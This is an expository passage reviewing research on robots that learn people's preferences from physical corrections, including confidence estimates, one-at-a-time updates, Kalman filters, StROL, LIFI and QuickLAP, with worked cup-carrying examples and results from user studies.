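Suppose the person can push only down or sideways, so k is 2, and λ is 1. Each newton of downward force raises closeness to the table by 0.04, and sideways force doesn't affect it. The wasted effort is then the square of the sideways force, and the confidence is 1 divided by that square. The weight on closeness to the table starts at 0, the learning rate is 1, and ν equals π, which makes the square root 1. The values of p are made up; real ones would come from recorded pushes.

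| Push | Change in closeness | Confidence β̂ | p | New weight, full update | New weight, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N down, 1 N sideways | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 5 N down, 10 N sideways | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 20 N down, 10 N sideways | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The top two pushes change the known feature by the same amount, so a robot that uses only the feature difference can't tell them apart. The confidence estimate separates them because it also uses the force. Four pushes like the second one would raise the weight to about 0.09 instead of 0.8, and the cup would stay level.

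The third push shows a weakness in the estimate. This person pushed twice as hard down as sideways, so they may well have wanted the cup lower, but the confidence is as low as for the second push. The formula measures the amount of wasted effort rather than its share of the total, so pushing twice as hard in the same direction cuts the confidence to a quarter. The fraction c partly makes up for this. A change of 0.8 is too large to look like random noise, so the robot still makes more than half of the update.

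Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot learns from every push if the noise setting ν is very small or very large. They recommend tuning ν on recorded pushes until the robot's weights barely change after pushes that its features can't explain, and change normally after pushes that they can. They had to do this tuning by hand.

### How this differs from learning one feature at a time

Both methods are meant to prevent unintended learning, and Bajcsy and Dragan worked on both. The one-at-a-time rule selects which known feature the robot learns about, while the confidence estimate sets how much it learns, if anything. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues cited the one-at-a-time rule but used the all-at-once rule as their baseline.

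The confidence method can update several features at once, but in practice it also works best when a push is aimed at only one. It estimates confidence separately for each feature because people tend to change several by accident. Take the earlier push of 8 newtons down and 6 newtons sideways, and suppose the person meant both to lower the cup and to move it away from the laptop. The two features together explain the push perfectly, but each one alone leaves much of the force unexplained, so the robot has low confidence in both and learns little about either. The one-at-a-time rule would at least have fully updated one of them.

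The robot can run the separate searches in parallel, but it needs recorded pushes for each feature.

### Tests with recorded pushes and live learning

To collect these pushes, Bobu and colleagues had twelve people correct a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. They asked each person to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person, with one push per run. The arm did not learn from the pushes. Afterwards, they calculated the confidence for each push as if the robot knew only some of the features, so the known features could explain a push in one calculation but not in another.

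Confidence was higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). But going by the F value, this difference accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in confidence. Confidence has no upper limit, so a few very efficient pushes can inflate the variation and make the difference look smaller than it is. Estimates were close to zero when the robot didn't know the feature and ranged widely when it did, because some people pushed much more efficiently than others. So high confidence is good evidence that the robot knows the feature, but low confidence is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

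The researchers then tested the method during live learning, again with twelve people. The arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot had the feature that needed correcting in only one task of each pair. Each person did all four tasks with the all-at-once rule and with the confidence method, without knowing how either worked. This avoids a problem with the one-at-a-time study, where knowing the rule could have changed how people taught or rated the robot.

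| | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the arm's actual motion and the ideal one, in feature totals | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Smaller with confidence (p = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights traveled | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter with confidence (p = 0.0025) |

Smaller updates shorten the distance by themselves, as in the one-at-a-time study, so the results for the actual motion are more informative. A robot that never learned would also avoid mistakes when it lacked the feature, but it would do badly when it had the feature. With the feature, the confidence method did about as well as the all-at-once rule, so the robot must still have learned from most of the pushes it could explain.

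People also reported less unintended learning with the confidence method. Bobu and colleagues report F(1,7) = 9.15 with p = 0.0046, but an F of 9.15 with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is still significant. People did not feel that the robot completed the task or understood them any better. On half the tasks it couldn't have, because it had no way to represent what they wanted. Discarding a push about the laptop stops the robot from learning something false about the table, but the cup still passes over the laptop.

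### Teaching the missing feature

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working closely with a person could stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) have the robot use such a request to learn a new feature. When the robot can't explain a push, it asks the person to guide the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. For the laptop, the person would start with the cup right above the keyboard and move it away.

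A neural network then learns to give each position a number that decreases along the guided path. The person doesn't have to supply any numbers, since the order of the positions is enough. A path with 20 recorded positions contains 190 pairs in which the earlier position should score higher, so even a short motion provides many comparisons. The robot adds the new feature to its list and goes back to learning weights from pushes.

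In experiments on a seven-jointed arm and in a user study in simulation, this method needed less data than learning the whole objective from complete demonstrations, and the result worked better in situations outside the training data. A guided path concerns only the laptop, while a complete demonstration mixes everything the person cares about, so the robot has to work out which part concerns the laptop.

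The person's guidance can still be ambiguous. Leading the cup away from the laptop may also lead it away from another object beside it. This is how the four models that Ngui and colleagues trained came to avoid a whole area. Paths that leave the laptop in several directions would help. The new feature also needs a suitable scale, or the one-at-a-time rule will select it too often or too rarely.

A robot may also be able to say what it is unsure about, as the arm in *Robots That Know What to Ask* did. People in that study practiced with a coffee feature, and the researchers then tested features for a human and a laptop. A robot can express this uncertainty only if it already has some version of the feature. Otherwise, the person has to supply the idea for it.

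### When the feature exists but gives the wrong answer

A robot can fail to explain a push even though it has the right feature. Suppose it learned its laptop feature with the laptop always at the left end of the table. If someone moves the laptop to the right, the feature may still measure distance from the left end. Then, when the person pushes the cup away from the laptop, the robot can't explain the push with any feature it knows.

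Lourenço and colleagues point out that a robot which always responds by learning a new feature will keep accumulating features, which can lead it to learn false connections. Duplicates also distort the weights. If a robot has two copies of the laptop feature and a push changes both by 0.2, all-at-once learning raises both weights by 0.2, so the total weight on the laptop rises by 0.4 instead of 0.2. One-at-a-time learning avoids this by updating only one copy, but when a push changes both copies equally, the robot has no good basis for choosing which one to update.

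Their 2023 method therefore distinguishes a missing feature from one that fails in a new setting. If the feature is missing, the person teaches it as before. If it exists but fails, the robot keeps it and adds training data for more arrangements, such as laptops in other places. They demonstrated this with physical corrections from people and a simulated seven-jointed arm.

### Learning a feature that the person can understand

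A person cannot easily check which feature a neural network has learned from guided paths. The network may have learned distance from the laptop or distance from that end of the table, and the two look the same until someone moves the laptop. *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called LIFI. When the robot does something wrong, the person intervenes. The robot then learns a feature that explains its mistake in terms a person can understand, and uses that feature to change its behavior.

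*Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues, 2024) set out a detailed design for this a year earlier. The person stops the robot by pressing a red button, which is a simpler intervention than a push. For example, if the robot points a knife at the person and they stop it, the robot asks whether they want it to change the knife's orientation.

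A stop contains no force or direction, so the robot can't compare it with an easier correction. A neural network instead receives the paths of the robot and the objects around it, and the time of the stop. It outputs one feature from a list, such as the orientation of an object. A second network controls the robot and takes this feature as an extra input alongside the positions of the robot and the objects. The feature is a label for what went wrong rather than a measurement with a weight. It can indicate that orientation matters, but the controller still needs a way to determine which orientation would be better.

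To train the networks, the researchers planned to have 40 people watch a robot do household tasks and stop it when they disliked what it did. Each person would then choose the faulty feature on a screen and demonstrate the correct behavior. The tasks were loading a dishwasher, putting away bleach, sweeping up plastic that stood in for glass, and cutting play-dough cookies with a real knife.

The design assumes that two people who stop the robot in the same situation do so for the same reason, and that people with different preferences stop it at different times. Someone who wants more space around obstacles will press the button earlier, which also indicates how much space they want. But two people could stop the robot's knife at the same moment, one because of its angle and the other because of its speed, and the network would give the same output for both.

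In a pilot study with 13 people, many did not press the button until the robot had already failed beyond repair, for instance by sweeping all the glass onto the floor. The timing of a stop can therefore be a poor guide to when the trouble began. The researchers planned to add a warning button so people could flag a likely mistake without stopping the robot. Some people also saw nothing wrong with collisions, so the researchers decided to tell participants that the robot should avoid collisions.

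The list of features also came from the pilot. The reasons people gave for stopping the robot concerned an object's orientation, its position relative to other objects, and the robot's speed. These categories are much broader than "distance from the laptop", so a robot that has never encountered a laptop could still infer that the cup is in the wrong place relative to something nearby.

The 2025 evaluation had 48 participants, and each saw the robot under only one condition. Adding features through LIFI improved the robot's performance compared with a version that had none. People also rated workload, usability and trust more favorably.

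Those ratings could have improved because the robot behaved better, or because it gave people its guess about why they had stopped it. *Improving Learning from Demonstration in Real-World Scenarios* (Botti, 2024) presents LIFI partly as a way to give people more feedback when a robot fails, so the explanation is meant to have an effect of its own. A comparison with a robot that has no features can't separate the two effects. The 2024 plan included a condition that could help separate them, in which the robot works out one feature but deliberately names and uses another. If people trusted that robot as much as the normal one, they would be responding to the explanation more than to its accuracy. Performance does not depend on people's opinions in the same way, so it is stronger evidence that the features themselves help.

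LIFI attributes each interruption to one feature, so it shares the main assumption of one-at-a-time learning, which Hedlund-Botti and colleagues cite as earlier work. The 2024 design also has the same weakness with missing features. Its network must choose from its list, so if a person stops the robot because it is too noisy, the network will attribute the interruption to orientation, position or speed. However, the person hears the guess and can notice that it is wrong, whereas a robot that silently raises its weight on closeness to the table gives the person no warning.

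### A clumsy push can look like a missing feature

The methods that start from a push depend on the robot detecting a push it can't explain, and the force alone may not show whether the robot lacks a feature. Suppose a person pushes 5 newtons down and 5 newtons sideways, and the robot's only feature is height. They may have wanted the cup lower and let their hand drift, or they may have pushed in exactly the right direction to move the cup away from a lamp above and beside it. The force is the same, so the confidence is 0.04 in both cases. If the robot learns from the push, it may learn something false about height, but if it asks for help, it may ask someone whose hand slipped to teach it a feature that doesn't exist.

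Bobu and colleagues found both kinds of error when they had twelve people guide a robot arm through the whole motion of carrying a cup from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot had features for efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 motions gave the robot high confidence in the right feature. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was correctly low.

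From a different starting position, however, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot was then highly confident that these people cared about the laptop, because that known feature happened to explain their motion and none of their effort appeared wasted.

The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot did have a feature for. The feature adds up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best motion drops the cup to the table immediately and then slides it along. Most people lowered it gradually, which is smoother and more natural. The robot treated these motions as noisy and could not clearly identify the feature from a single example. The people had moved the cup correctly by their own definition of "close to the table", which differed from the designer's.

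More examples helped in both cases. With all twelve motions, the robot correctly identified closeness to the table, and it became less confident in the laptop explanation, though it still slightly favored that explanation. Bobu and colleagues conclude that a robot needs varied input to detect a missing feature, especially if it has many features, because one of them will usually fit any single push. But a few seconds of corrections from one person provide little variety, and repetition only averages out random slips. If a person's hand always drifts toward their body, every push meant to change the cup's height will also move it sideways, toward them. The pushes would look the same if the person wanted the cup nearer and the robot had no feature for that.

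## How does the rule fare against later ways of handling imprecise pushes?

A robot that learns one feature at a time either accepts a change completely or ignores it. Later methods let the robot accept each change in part. When Mehta and colleagues had twelve people teach a robot arm, one-at-a-time learning ended with almost five times the regret of their own method, StROL. But the comparison favored StROL, because they had already trained it on a short list of things people were likely to want, and two of the three test tasks were on that list.

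### A variance for every weight

So far, the robot has stored only its best guess for each weight. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley also store a variance, which measures how unsure the robot is of that guess. The robot treats each push as a noisy measurement of what the person wants and combines the measurements with a Kalman filter, a method that engineers also use to track aircraft from noisy radar readings. The update is

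θ′ = θ + K ΔΦ

K = P Hᵀ (H P Hᵀ + N)⁻¹

P′ = (I − K H) P

This is all-at-once learning with the learning rate replaced by a gain K. P holds the variances of the weights, and N holds those of the accidental changes in a push. H describes how the best path's feature totals respond to each weight, so its columns are the lists J_i that the one-at-a-time shortcut avoids computing. Losey and O'Malley also add a little to P before each update, because people may not know exactly what they want from one correction to the next.

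If each weight affects only its own feature, at a rate of 1, the gain for a weight is its variance divided by the sum of its variance and the push's variance. In the cup example, suppose the robot is unsure of its table weight of 0 (variance 0.16, a typical error of 0.4) and fairly sure of its cup weight of 0.5 (variance 0.01, a typical error of 0.1). Accidental changes have a variance of 0.04. The gains are then 0.8 for the table and 0.2 for the cup, and the push of (+0.4, −0.2) gives

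(0, 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.4, 0.2 × −0.2) = (0.32, 0.46).

The robot takes the low, level path, which scores 0.62 against 0.56 for the next best. The table below compares the squared weight error for this push and three earlier cases, all starting at 0.25.

| What the person does | All-at-once | One-at-a-time | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One push of (+0.4, −0.2) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| One push of (+0.2, −0.3) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
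| Five pushes of (+0.1, −0.06) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Five pushes of (+0.1, −0.12) | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

One-at-a-time learning is better when it picks the right feature, but the filter loses much less when a push changes the unintended feature more than the intended one. The filter learns slowly from many small pushes because the variance falls with each one. Over five pushes, the table weight's gain drops from 0.8 to 0.19.

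These results depend on the starting variances. If the robot were equally unsure of both weights, both gains would be 0.8, and the first update would be the same as all-at-once learning with a lower learning rate. If it were wrongly sure of the cup weight, a deliberate twist of +0.3 would move that weight by only 0.06, while one-at-a-time learning would move it by the full 0.3. The variance falls by the same amount whether the push is careful or clumsy. Losey and O'Malley note that the robot can calculate its next variance before the person pushes.

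The filter can also use the links between features. In the earlier example, the true weights were (0.8, 0.5), but a push of (+0.2, −0.3) led the one-at-a-time shortcut from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.2). With the J_i lists from that example and the variances above, the filter reaches about (0.83, 0.48), because it attributes much of the tilt to the lower path. Even if both weights start with a variance of 0.16, it reaches (0.73, 0.32). However, computing H requires extra planning.

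Losey and O'Malley tested the filter on a simulated arm carrying coffee. The robot had to learn whether to move over a laptop and across a table, in 48 arrangements of the start position and the two objects. In each arrangement, it planned a whole path and received a correction before moving on to the next. The simulated person was the biased one described earlier, who moves only the worst waypoint. This breaks the filter's assumption that errors are random and average zero.

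Over 100 runs, the filter learned faster and had lower regret than all-at-once learning. The researchers set the all-at-once learning rate to the filter's average gain at each step, so the filter's advantage must have come from how it divided each step among the weights, not just from taking larger steps. They did not test one-at-a-time learning, so the table above is only a rough guide to how it would compare with the filter.

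Knowing the variances also helps after the person stops correcting. If a push away from a laptop also moved the arm away from a table, the robot can plan for the worst case among the weights that are still plausible and stay clear of the table for now. One-at-a-time learning doesn't record which weights the person has taught the robot.

### When does an update bring the weights closer?

Mehta and colleagues treat the robot's weights as a moving system that should settle at the person's true weights, much as a pendulum settles at its lowest point. Engineers can show that a system settles by finding a quantity that keeps falling until it gets there. Here, that quantity is the squared weight error. If e is the list of gaps between the true weights and the current ones, g is the update and α is the learning rate, the squared error after the update is

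‖e − αg‖² = ‖e‖² + α²‖g‖² − 2α e·g

The update therefore brings the weights closer when

**α²‖g‖² − 2α e·g < 0**

This is the condition used earlier to find how large an accident each rule can tolerate, with the learning rate written out. The left side is exactly the change in squared error. In the cup example, e is (0.5, 0) and α is 1:

| Push and rule | Update g | ‖g‖² − 2 e·g | Squared error |
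|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.4, −0.2), all-at-once | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 | 0.25 to 0.05 |
| (+0.4, −0.2), one-at-a-time | (0.4, 0) | 0.16 − 0.40 = −0.24 | 0.25 to 0.01 |
| (+0.2, −0.3), all-at-once | (0.2, −0.3) | 0.13 − 0.20 = −0.07 | 0.25 to 0.18 |
| (+0.2, −0.3), one-at-a-time | (0, −0.3) | 0.09 − 0 = +0.09 | 0.25 to 0.34 |

For the robot to settle, later pushes must also meet the condition, and this gets harder as the weights improve. When the table weight was 0.5 too low, the limit on accidental tilt was 0.49 for all-at-once learning and 0.4 for one-at-a-time. When the weight is only 0.1 too low and the person raises closeness by exactly that much, the limit is 0.1 for both rules. If people's accidents don't shrink as the task nears completion, the weights of a robot with a fixed learning rate will keep fluctuating around the true values. Mehta and colleagues give the example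 of a person who pushes too hard, making the robot alternate between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it.

### Training a network on simulated mistakes

StROL, which stands for Stabilized and Robust Online Learning, changes the update so that more pushes meet the condition. It adds a correction term ĝ to the all-at-once update:

g̃ = g + ĝ

A small neural network computes ĝ from the push, the robot's state and action, and its current weights. The researchers train this network before anyone touches the robot. They draw a set of true weights from a prior describing what people are likely to want, calculate the push that would best teach those weights, and add random error to it. Then they adjust the network to minimize α²‖g̃‖² − 2α e·g̃ over many such examples. They can calculate e during training because they chose the true weights. On an ordinary eight-core computer, training took about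 10 minutes for the simulated arm and 45 minutes for the user study, according to VT-Collab.

The correction term is never longer than the original update, so it can cancel the update or at most double it, and the robot learns nothing when nobody is pushing it.

A version of the cup example shows how a prior helps. Suppose people want either a low, level cup, with weights of (0.5, 0.5), or a level cup at any height, with weights of (0, 0.5). The robot starts halfway between, at (0.25, 0.5). Someone who wants the cup low makes a clumsy push of (+0.2, −0.3). One-at-a-time learning moves the weights to (0.25, 0.2), which is equally far from both possibilities, so the robot still can't tell which one the person wants. All-at-once learning moves them to (0.45, 0.2), closer to the correct weights. A trained network could then add (0.05, 0.3), which is within the length limit, to reach exactly (0.5,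 0.5).

The network can cancel the tilt because nobody in its training examples wanted a tilted cup. One-at-a-time learning relies only on how much each feature changed.

However, StROL may be hard to teach when someone does want a tilted cup, perhaps to pour from it. Mehta and colleagues warn that too strong a correction term would prevent people from teaching anything outside the expected range, while too weak a term would have little effect. A designer has to set the strength by hand, and Mehta and colleagues recommend a weaker term when the prior or the model of human error is unreliable.

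### Simulated drivers and a simulated arm

The car and arm simulations that compared all-at-once with one-at-a-time learning also tested StROL and confidence weighting, which learns less from pushes that the known features explain poorly. For the arm, the prior contained two likely wishes: reach the plate and avoid the cup, or the reverse. For the car, the prior was that the driver behind would either change lanes and pass, or stay behind. The "unexpected wishes" rows below come from tests where the simulated people's true weights were spread evenly instead of following the prior. As before, the arm results are measured in regret and the car results in weight error, and lower is better.

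| Task and simulated error | One-at-a-time | Confidence weighting | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, no error | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arm, 25% noise (as in training) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| Arm, 50% noise and 50% bias | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Arm, unexpected wishes | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Car, no error | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Car, 10% noise (as in training) | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Car, 50% noise and 50% bias | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
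| Car, unexpected wishes | 1.10 | 1.01 | probably about 1.0 |

VT-Collab gives StROL's last result as 0.10, but this looks like a misprint, because the paper describes the methods as performing similarly in that test.

StROL's regret of 0.001 is less impressive because its network had trained on exactly the two opposite wishes that the arm had to tell apart in five corrections. One-at-a-time learning and confidence weighting had only a starting point halfway between those wishes. When the simulated people wanted other things, StROL's regret was not significantly different from that of one-at-a-time learning (p = 0.30), confidence weighting (p = 0.31) or all-at-once learning (p = 0.40). Its average regret was still the lowest, so a wrong prior removed most of StROL's advantage but did not make it worse than the others.

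The prior alone wasn't enough either. The researchers also trained a network to produce the whole update without starting from the all-at-once update. It used the same prior and simulated people, but its regret on the arm was 3.69 under training conditions, about 18 times that of one-at-a-time learning.

StROL can also work without prior information about what people want if it is trained on the kind of errors they make. In another arm simulation, the researchers trained it with preferences spread evenly across the possibilities, but gave every simulated person a consistent bias of 25 percent of the largest action. When they tested it on simulated people with the same kind of bias plus random noise, it had lower regret than every other method. Real people's biases vary with where they are reaching, so a network trained on one simulated bias would probably help them less.

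Neither one-at-a-time learning nor confidence weighting was consistently better. When errors were small, confidence weighting had less regret on the arm, and one-at-a-time learning had less error in the car. At the highest noise level, one-at-a-time learning did slightly better on the arm but worse in the car. Mehta and colleagues point out that confidence weighting can stop learning almost entirely when a person is very noisy, because nearly every push is then hard for the robot to explain.

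### Twelve people and a Franka arm

For the user study, Mehta and colleagues recruited twelve people at Virginia Tech, with an average age of 23.5. A seven-jointed Franka arm carried a cup across a table that held a plate and a pitcher of water. Each person taught it three tasks:

| Task | What people had to teach | Features | In StROL's prior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bring the cup to the plate, close to the table and away from the pitcher | 3 | Yes |
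| 2 | The same, with the cup at the right angle | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | Keep the cup upright and move away from the plate, the pitcher and the table | 4 | No |

Everyone taught each task with one-at-a-time learning, confidence weighting and StROL, in an order that varied from person to person. They watched the ideal motion before each task. The robot forgot what it had learned between trials. The averages over all three tasks were:

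| | One-at-a-time | Confidence weighting | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 4.90 | 2.42 | 1.03 |
| Time spent correcting | 2.50 s | 2.22 s | 1.38 s |

StROL was significantly better than each of the others on both measures (p < 0.05). People also rated it as more intuitive to teach and better at learning the task. The researchers analyzed the ratings as if 36 people had each done one task, but twelve people had each done three, so the analysis exaggerates how certain the result is. The differences are still large enough to remain significant under a more cautious test, because if the F values of 21.3 and 18.1 stayed the same with twelve people, both p-values would be far below 0.001.

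Correction time probably understates how hard the two older methods were to teach. Some people corrected the arm for a long time, yet its regret stayed high. Others gave up after a few corrections, so their correction times were short even though the arm still had the wrong weights.

The test was also harder for one-at-a-time learning here than in 2018, when at most two weights were wrong. The arm started each trial with random weights, so three or four could be wrong at once. If each update again closes a quarter of the remaining gap in any weight it changes, then after eight timesteps of accurate pushing with four wrong weights, 10 percent of each gap remains under all-at-once learning and 56 percent under one-at-a-time learning. With every method, the robot also took two to four seconds to update its weights after a correction. This delay may have hurt one-at-a-time learning most, because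 it relies on people seeing what is still wrong and correcting that next.

A poor implementation of the rule is an unlikely explanation. Bajcsy and Losey, who helped to devise one-at-a-time learning, also worked on StROL.

Most of StROL's advantage could still come from its prior, a list of likely wishes. A fairer test would give every method the same list. For example, after each one-at-a-time update, the robot could move its weights partway toward the nearest wish on the list. Task 3, which StROL had not trained on, gives some evidence that it doesn't depend entirely on the list. The researchers report consistently lower regret for StROL across all participants and tasks. But they don't publish separate averages for Task 3, and one new task can't show how StROL would handle the range of things people want at home.

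The study had no all-at-once condition, so it neither confirms nor overturns the 2018 result. One-at-a-time learning could be much worse than StROL and still be better than updating every weight. This was the case for the simulated arm at the highest noise level.

### Later papers cite the rule but test other methods

*StROL* is the main later work that compares one-at-a-time learning with alternatives. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets several corrections together and compares this with learning from each one separately and with learning only from the final path.

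More recent papers use other baselines. Ngui and colleagues cite one-at-a-time learning, the Kalman filter and StROL as earlier work, but they compare their method only with Feature Expansive Reward Learning, because they want the robot to learn new features rather than weights for existing ones. Wang and Fitzgerald use 876 corrections from 120 people to study what a robot can learn from the moments before a person intervenes. The baseline they take from other work is an adapted version of MILE, which models both when and how people intervene.

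*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the idea behind the rule. The robot receives a push and a spoken comment together. In one version, a language model identifies which features the comment is about, and the robot learns from the push almost entirely about those features. This restricts learning as the one-at-a-time rule does, but it selects features based on the comment rather than the size of the feature change, and it can select several at once.

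The researchers compared this version with learning about every feature from the push alone. They scaled the learned and true weights to the same length so that the error measured only the balance between the weights. In a simulated driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, restricting the update cut the error from 0.59 to 0.30. In a simulated arm task with one obstacle, it made almost no difference, with an error of 0.100 compared with 0.102.

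The full version of QuickLAP also uses a language model to suggest how far each weight should move. Its error was 0.08 in the driving task and 0.04 in the arm task. Choosing the right features therefore accounted for only part of the possible improvement. A push can also change the right feature by the wrong amount, and one-at-a-time learning doesn't correct for this because it takes the size of each update directly from the push.

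## Can the robot get clearer evidence of what the person meant?

Every update rule so far relies on the push. When a push changes two features by similar amounts, no rule can reliably identify which one the person meant to change, so the robot needs other evidence. The person could provide it by rearranging the table, saying a few words or answering a question, and the robot could also use the timing and pattern of the push.

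### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Ngui and colleagues let the person correct the scene instead of the robot's motion. The robot replays a fixed motion while the person moves objects around, until the motion becomes acceptable. The path's length and height and the arm's posture stay the same, so only the object that the person moved can explain the edit.

Suppose a robot has features for distance from the laptop, distance from the cup on the table, and path length. Dragging the arm away from the laptop might change them by (+0.3, +0.3, +0.1), while sliding the laptop away from the arm would change them by (+0.3, 0, 0). All-at-once and one-at-a-time learning would make the same update when the person slides the laptop, because only one feature changes.

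Ngui and colleagues use the edits to learn a new feature rather than a weight. When a cup stood beside the laptop, none of their four models learned from arm motions to avoid only the laptop, but one did when the researchers moved the laptop instead. That model represents each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, so sliding the laptop 20 centimeters left changes the laptop's relative position just as moving the hand 20 centimeters right would, without changing the cup's. Two models that had to infer these relative positions learned to avoid too wide an area, and the fourth never linked the feature to the laptop. A clearer correction therefore helps only if the model can represent what changed.

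The researchers made all the edits themselves and ran no user study, so it isn't known whether other people would move the right object. An edit can also be ambiguous, since sliding the laptop away from the arm's path may bring it closer to the table's edge. And a person who can only move objects on the table can't show the robot that the cup in its gripper is tilted.

Ngui and colleagues built their system in extended reality, where the person edits a virtual scene. In a real kitchen, someone who moves the laptop out of the way has solved the problem for the moment and may see no reason to teach the robot anything.

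### The moment a person steps in

The robot can use the timing of a correction as evidence without any extra effort from the person. Someone who lets the arm move for five seconds before grabbing it has at least tolerated the motion up to then.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shapes into colored holes. They trained a network to predict when a person with a given goal would intervene. A robot can use these predictions to infer a person's goal from when they intervene. For example, if someone who wanted the shape in the red hole would have had no reason to step in yet, the red hole becomes a less likely goal. The researchers combined this timing evidence with where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first moved it.

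For corrections that began in the first 90 percent of the motion, combining timing and position located the goal better than using either alone. When the researchers included corrections from the last 10 percent, the combination did worse than position alone. Timing also added nothing once the researchers knew where the person had let go of the gripper, because people usually let go very close to the goal.

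The last tenth matters because most people waited until then to start correcting. Only 876 corrections, about a quarter, began earlier. The combination always gave timing a weight of 0.8 and position a weight of 0.2. The researchers had chosen these weights using earlier corrections, so the combination may have relied too heavily on timing near the end.

Wang and Fitzgerald used those 876 corrections to learn a score for the robot's behavior. They assumed that each moment before a person stepped in was worse than the previous one, and that each moment of the corrected motion was better than the matching moment of the robot's plan. They then used the scores to locate the goal and to predict how soon the person would step in. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

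| Moments compared | Error in locating the goal (KL divergence) | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before the person stepped in | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| After the person stepped in | 0.07 | 1.18 s |

A model that used both kinds of comparison did well on both tasks, including with people it had not trained on. It was not significantly better on either task than the best model that used only one kind.

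Both studies tested whether a robot can infer a goal (the right hole for a shape), not whether timing can separate single features such as height and tilt. Neither used its results to control a robot. The scores also had a more flexible form than a weighted sum of features. When Wang and Fitzgerald restricted them to a weighted sum, the errors in locating the goal rose from 0.16 to 2.10 and from 0.07 to 1.57.

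A robot could still look for the feature that was getting worse just before the push. If the cup had been approaching the laptop for a second while its height stayed the same, the laptop is more likely the reason for the push. This doesn't help if the cup has been too high since the start.

### Recognizing the kind of push

In *TATIC*, Song, Liang and Zheng (2026) trained a network to sort brief pushes into five requests: take a different path, keep a wider safety margin, slow down, stop, or switch to another target. They recorded 500 episodes on a seven-jointed arm, with contacts lasting 0.53 to 1.98 seconds, and kept 15 percent of the arm's trajectories for testing.

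They scored each request by F1, which combines the share of the network's labels that were right with the share of real cases it found. The average was 0.904 out of 1, and still 0.871 on 250 episodes with rearranged workspaces.

The network recognized "slow down" with a score of 0.93. This is useful because bending the planned path can make a backward pull look like a request to speed up later. The network most often confused "take a different path" with "keep a wider safety margin", since people push sideways for both.

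Much of the network's accuracy came from context, such as how close the contact was to the edge of the work area, whether the push pointed toward a possible target, and where on the arm the person was pushing. Given only the force and the arm's planned speed, the network scored 0.583, so the force of a brief push is ambiguous even to a network trained to interpret it.

None of the five requests names a feature such as height or tilt. When the request is for a different path, the network outputs a direction and a distance for shifting the hand, but no rotation, so it would not copy a tilt, whether accidental or deliberate. The system changes the current motion without learning weights or adapting to individual people. Song and colleagues don't report how many people supplied the pushes.

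### A few words along with the push

Someone who says "lower" while pressing the cup down removes most of the doubt between height and tilt. QuickLAP, the method by Abi Nader and colleagues that combines pushes with speech, updates each weight by

θ_i′ = θ_i + (σ_i² ΔΦ_i + μ_i) / (Λ_i σ_i² + 1)

Here μ_i is the change in feature i's weight that a language model infers from the person's words, and σ_i² is large when that inference is uncertain. Λ_i sets how strongly the robot resists changing that weight. Λ_i is small for features the words are about and large for the rest.

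In the cup example, the weights start at (0, 0.5) and the push gives (+0.4, −0.2). Suppose the language model infers a change of +0.5 for the table and none for the cup, with σ² equal to 1 for both. If Λ is 1 for the table and 100 for the cup, the new weights are (0.45, 0.498), so the accidental tilt has almost no effect.

If the person says only "careful", the language model may mark both features as relevant but give little information about how either weight should change. With a very large σ² and a Λ of 1 for both, the rule becomes all-at-once learning and gives (0.4, 0.3), and the correction is still ambiguous.

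Abi Nader and colleagues tested the method with two groups. Twelve experts corrected a Franka robot arm with a 3D mouse, and the robot learned more accurate weights from their speech and movements together than from their movements alone. Fifteen non-experts then corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel while talking to it. The car's learned behavior was closer to the target when it used both speech and steering than when it used steering alone (p = 0.040). Participants also ranked the version with speech higher (p = 0.022) and found it more understandable (p = 0.023), but not significantly easier to use.

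The full method also beat a version that updated the weights from language alone (p = 0.015), so the steering still mattered. The two had performed about equally in simulation, but real people often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any of the car's features. One person said "stay away" while steering toward the obstacle, and the words kept the robot from learning the opposite of what the person wanted.

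The study did not include one-at-a-time learning, so it can't show how much better words are than picking the largest change. Speech also added a delay of roughly three to six seconds: about one second for recording, one to two for transcription, and 0.4 to 1.5 for each of two calls to a language model. In the ten-person study of physical corrections, the whole motion lasted fifteen seconds. Abi Nader and colleagues expect smaller models to bring the delay below one second.

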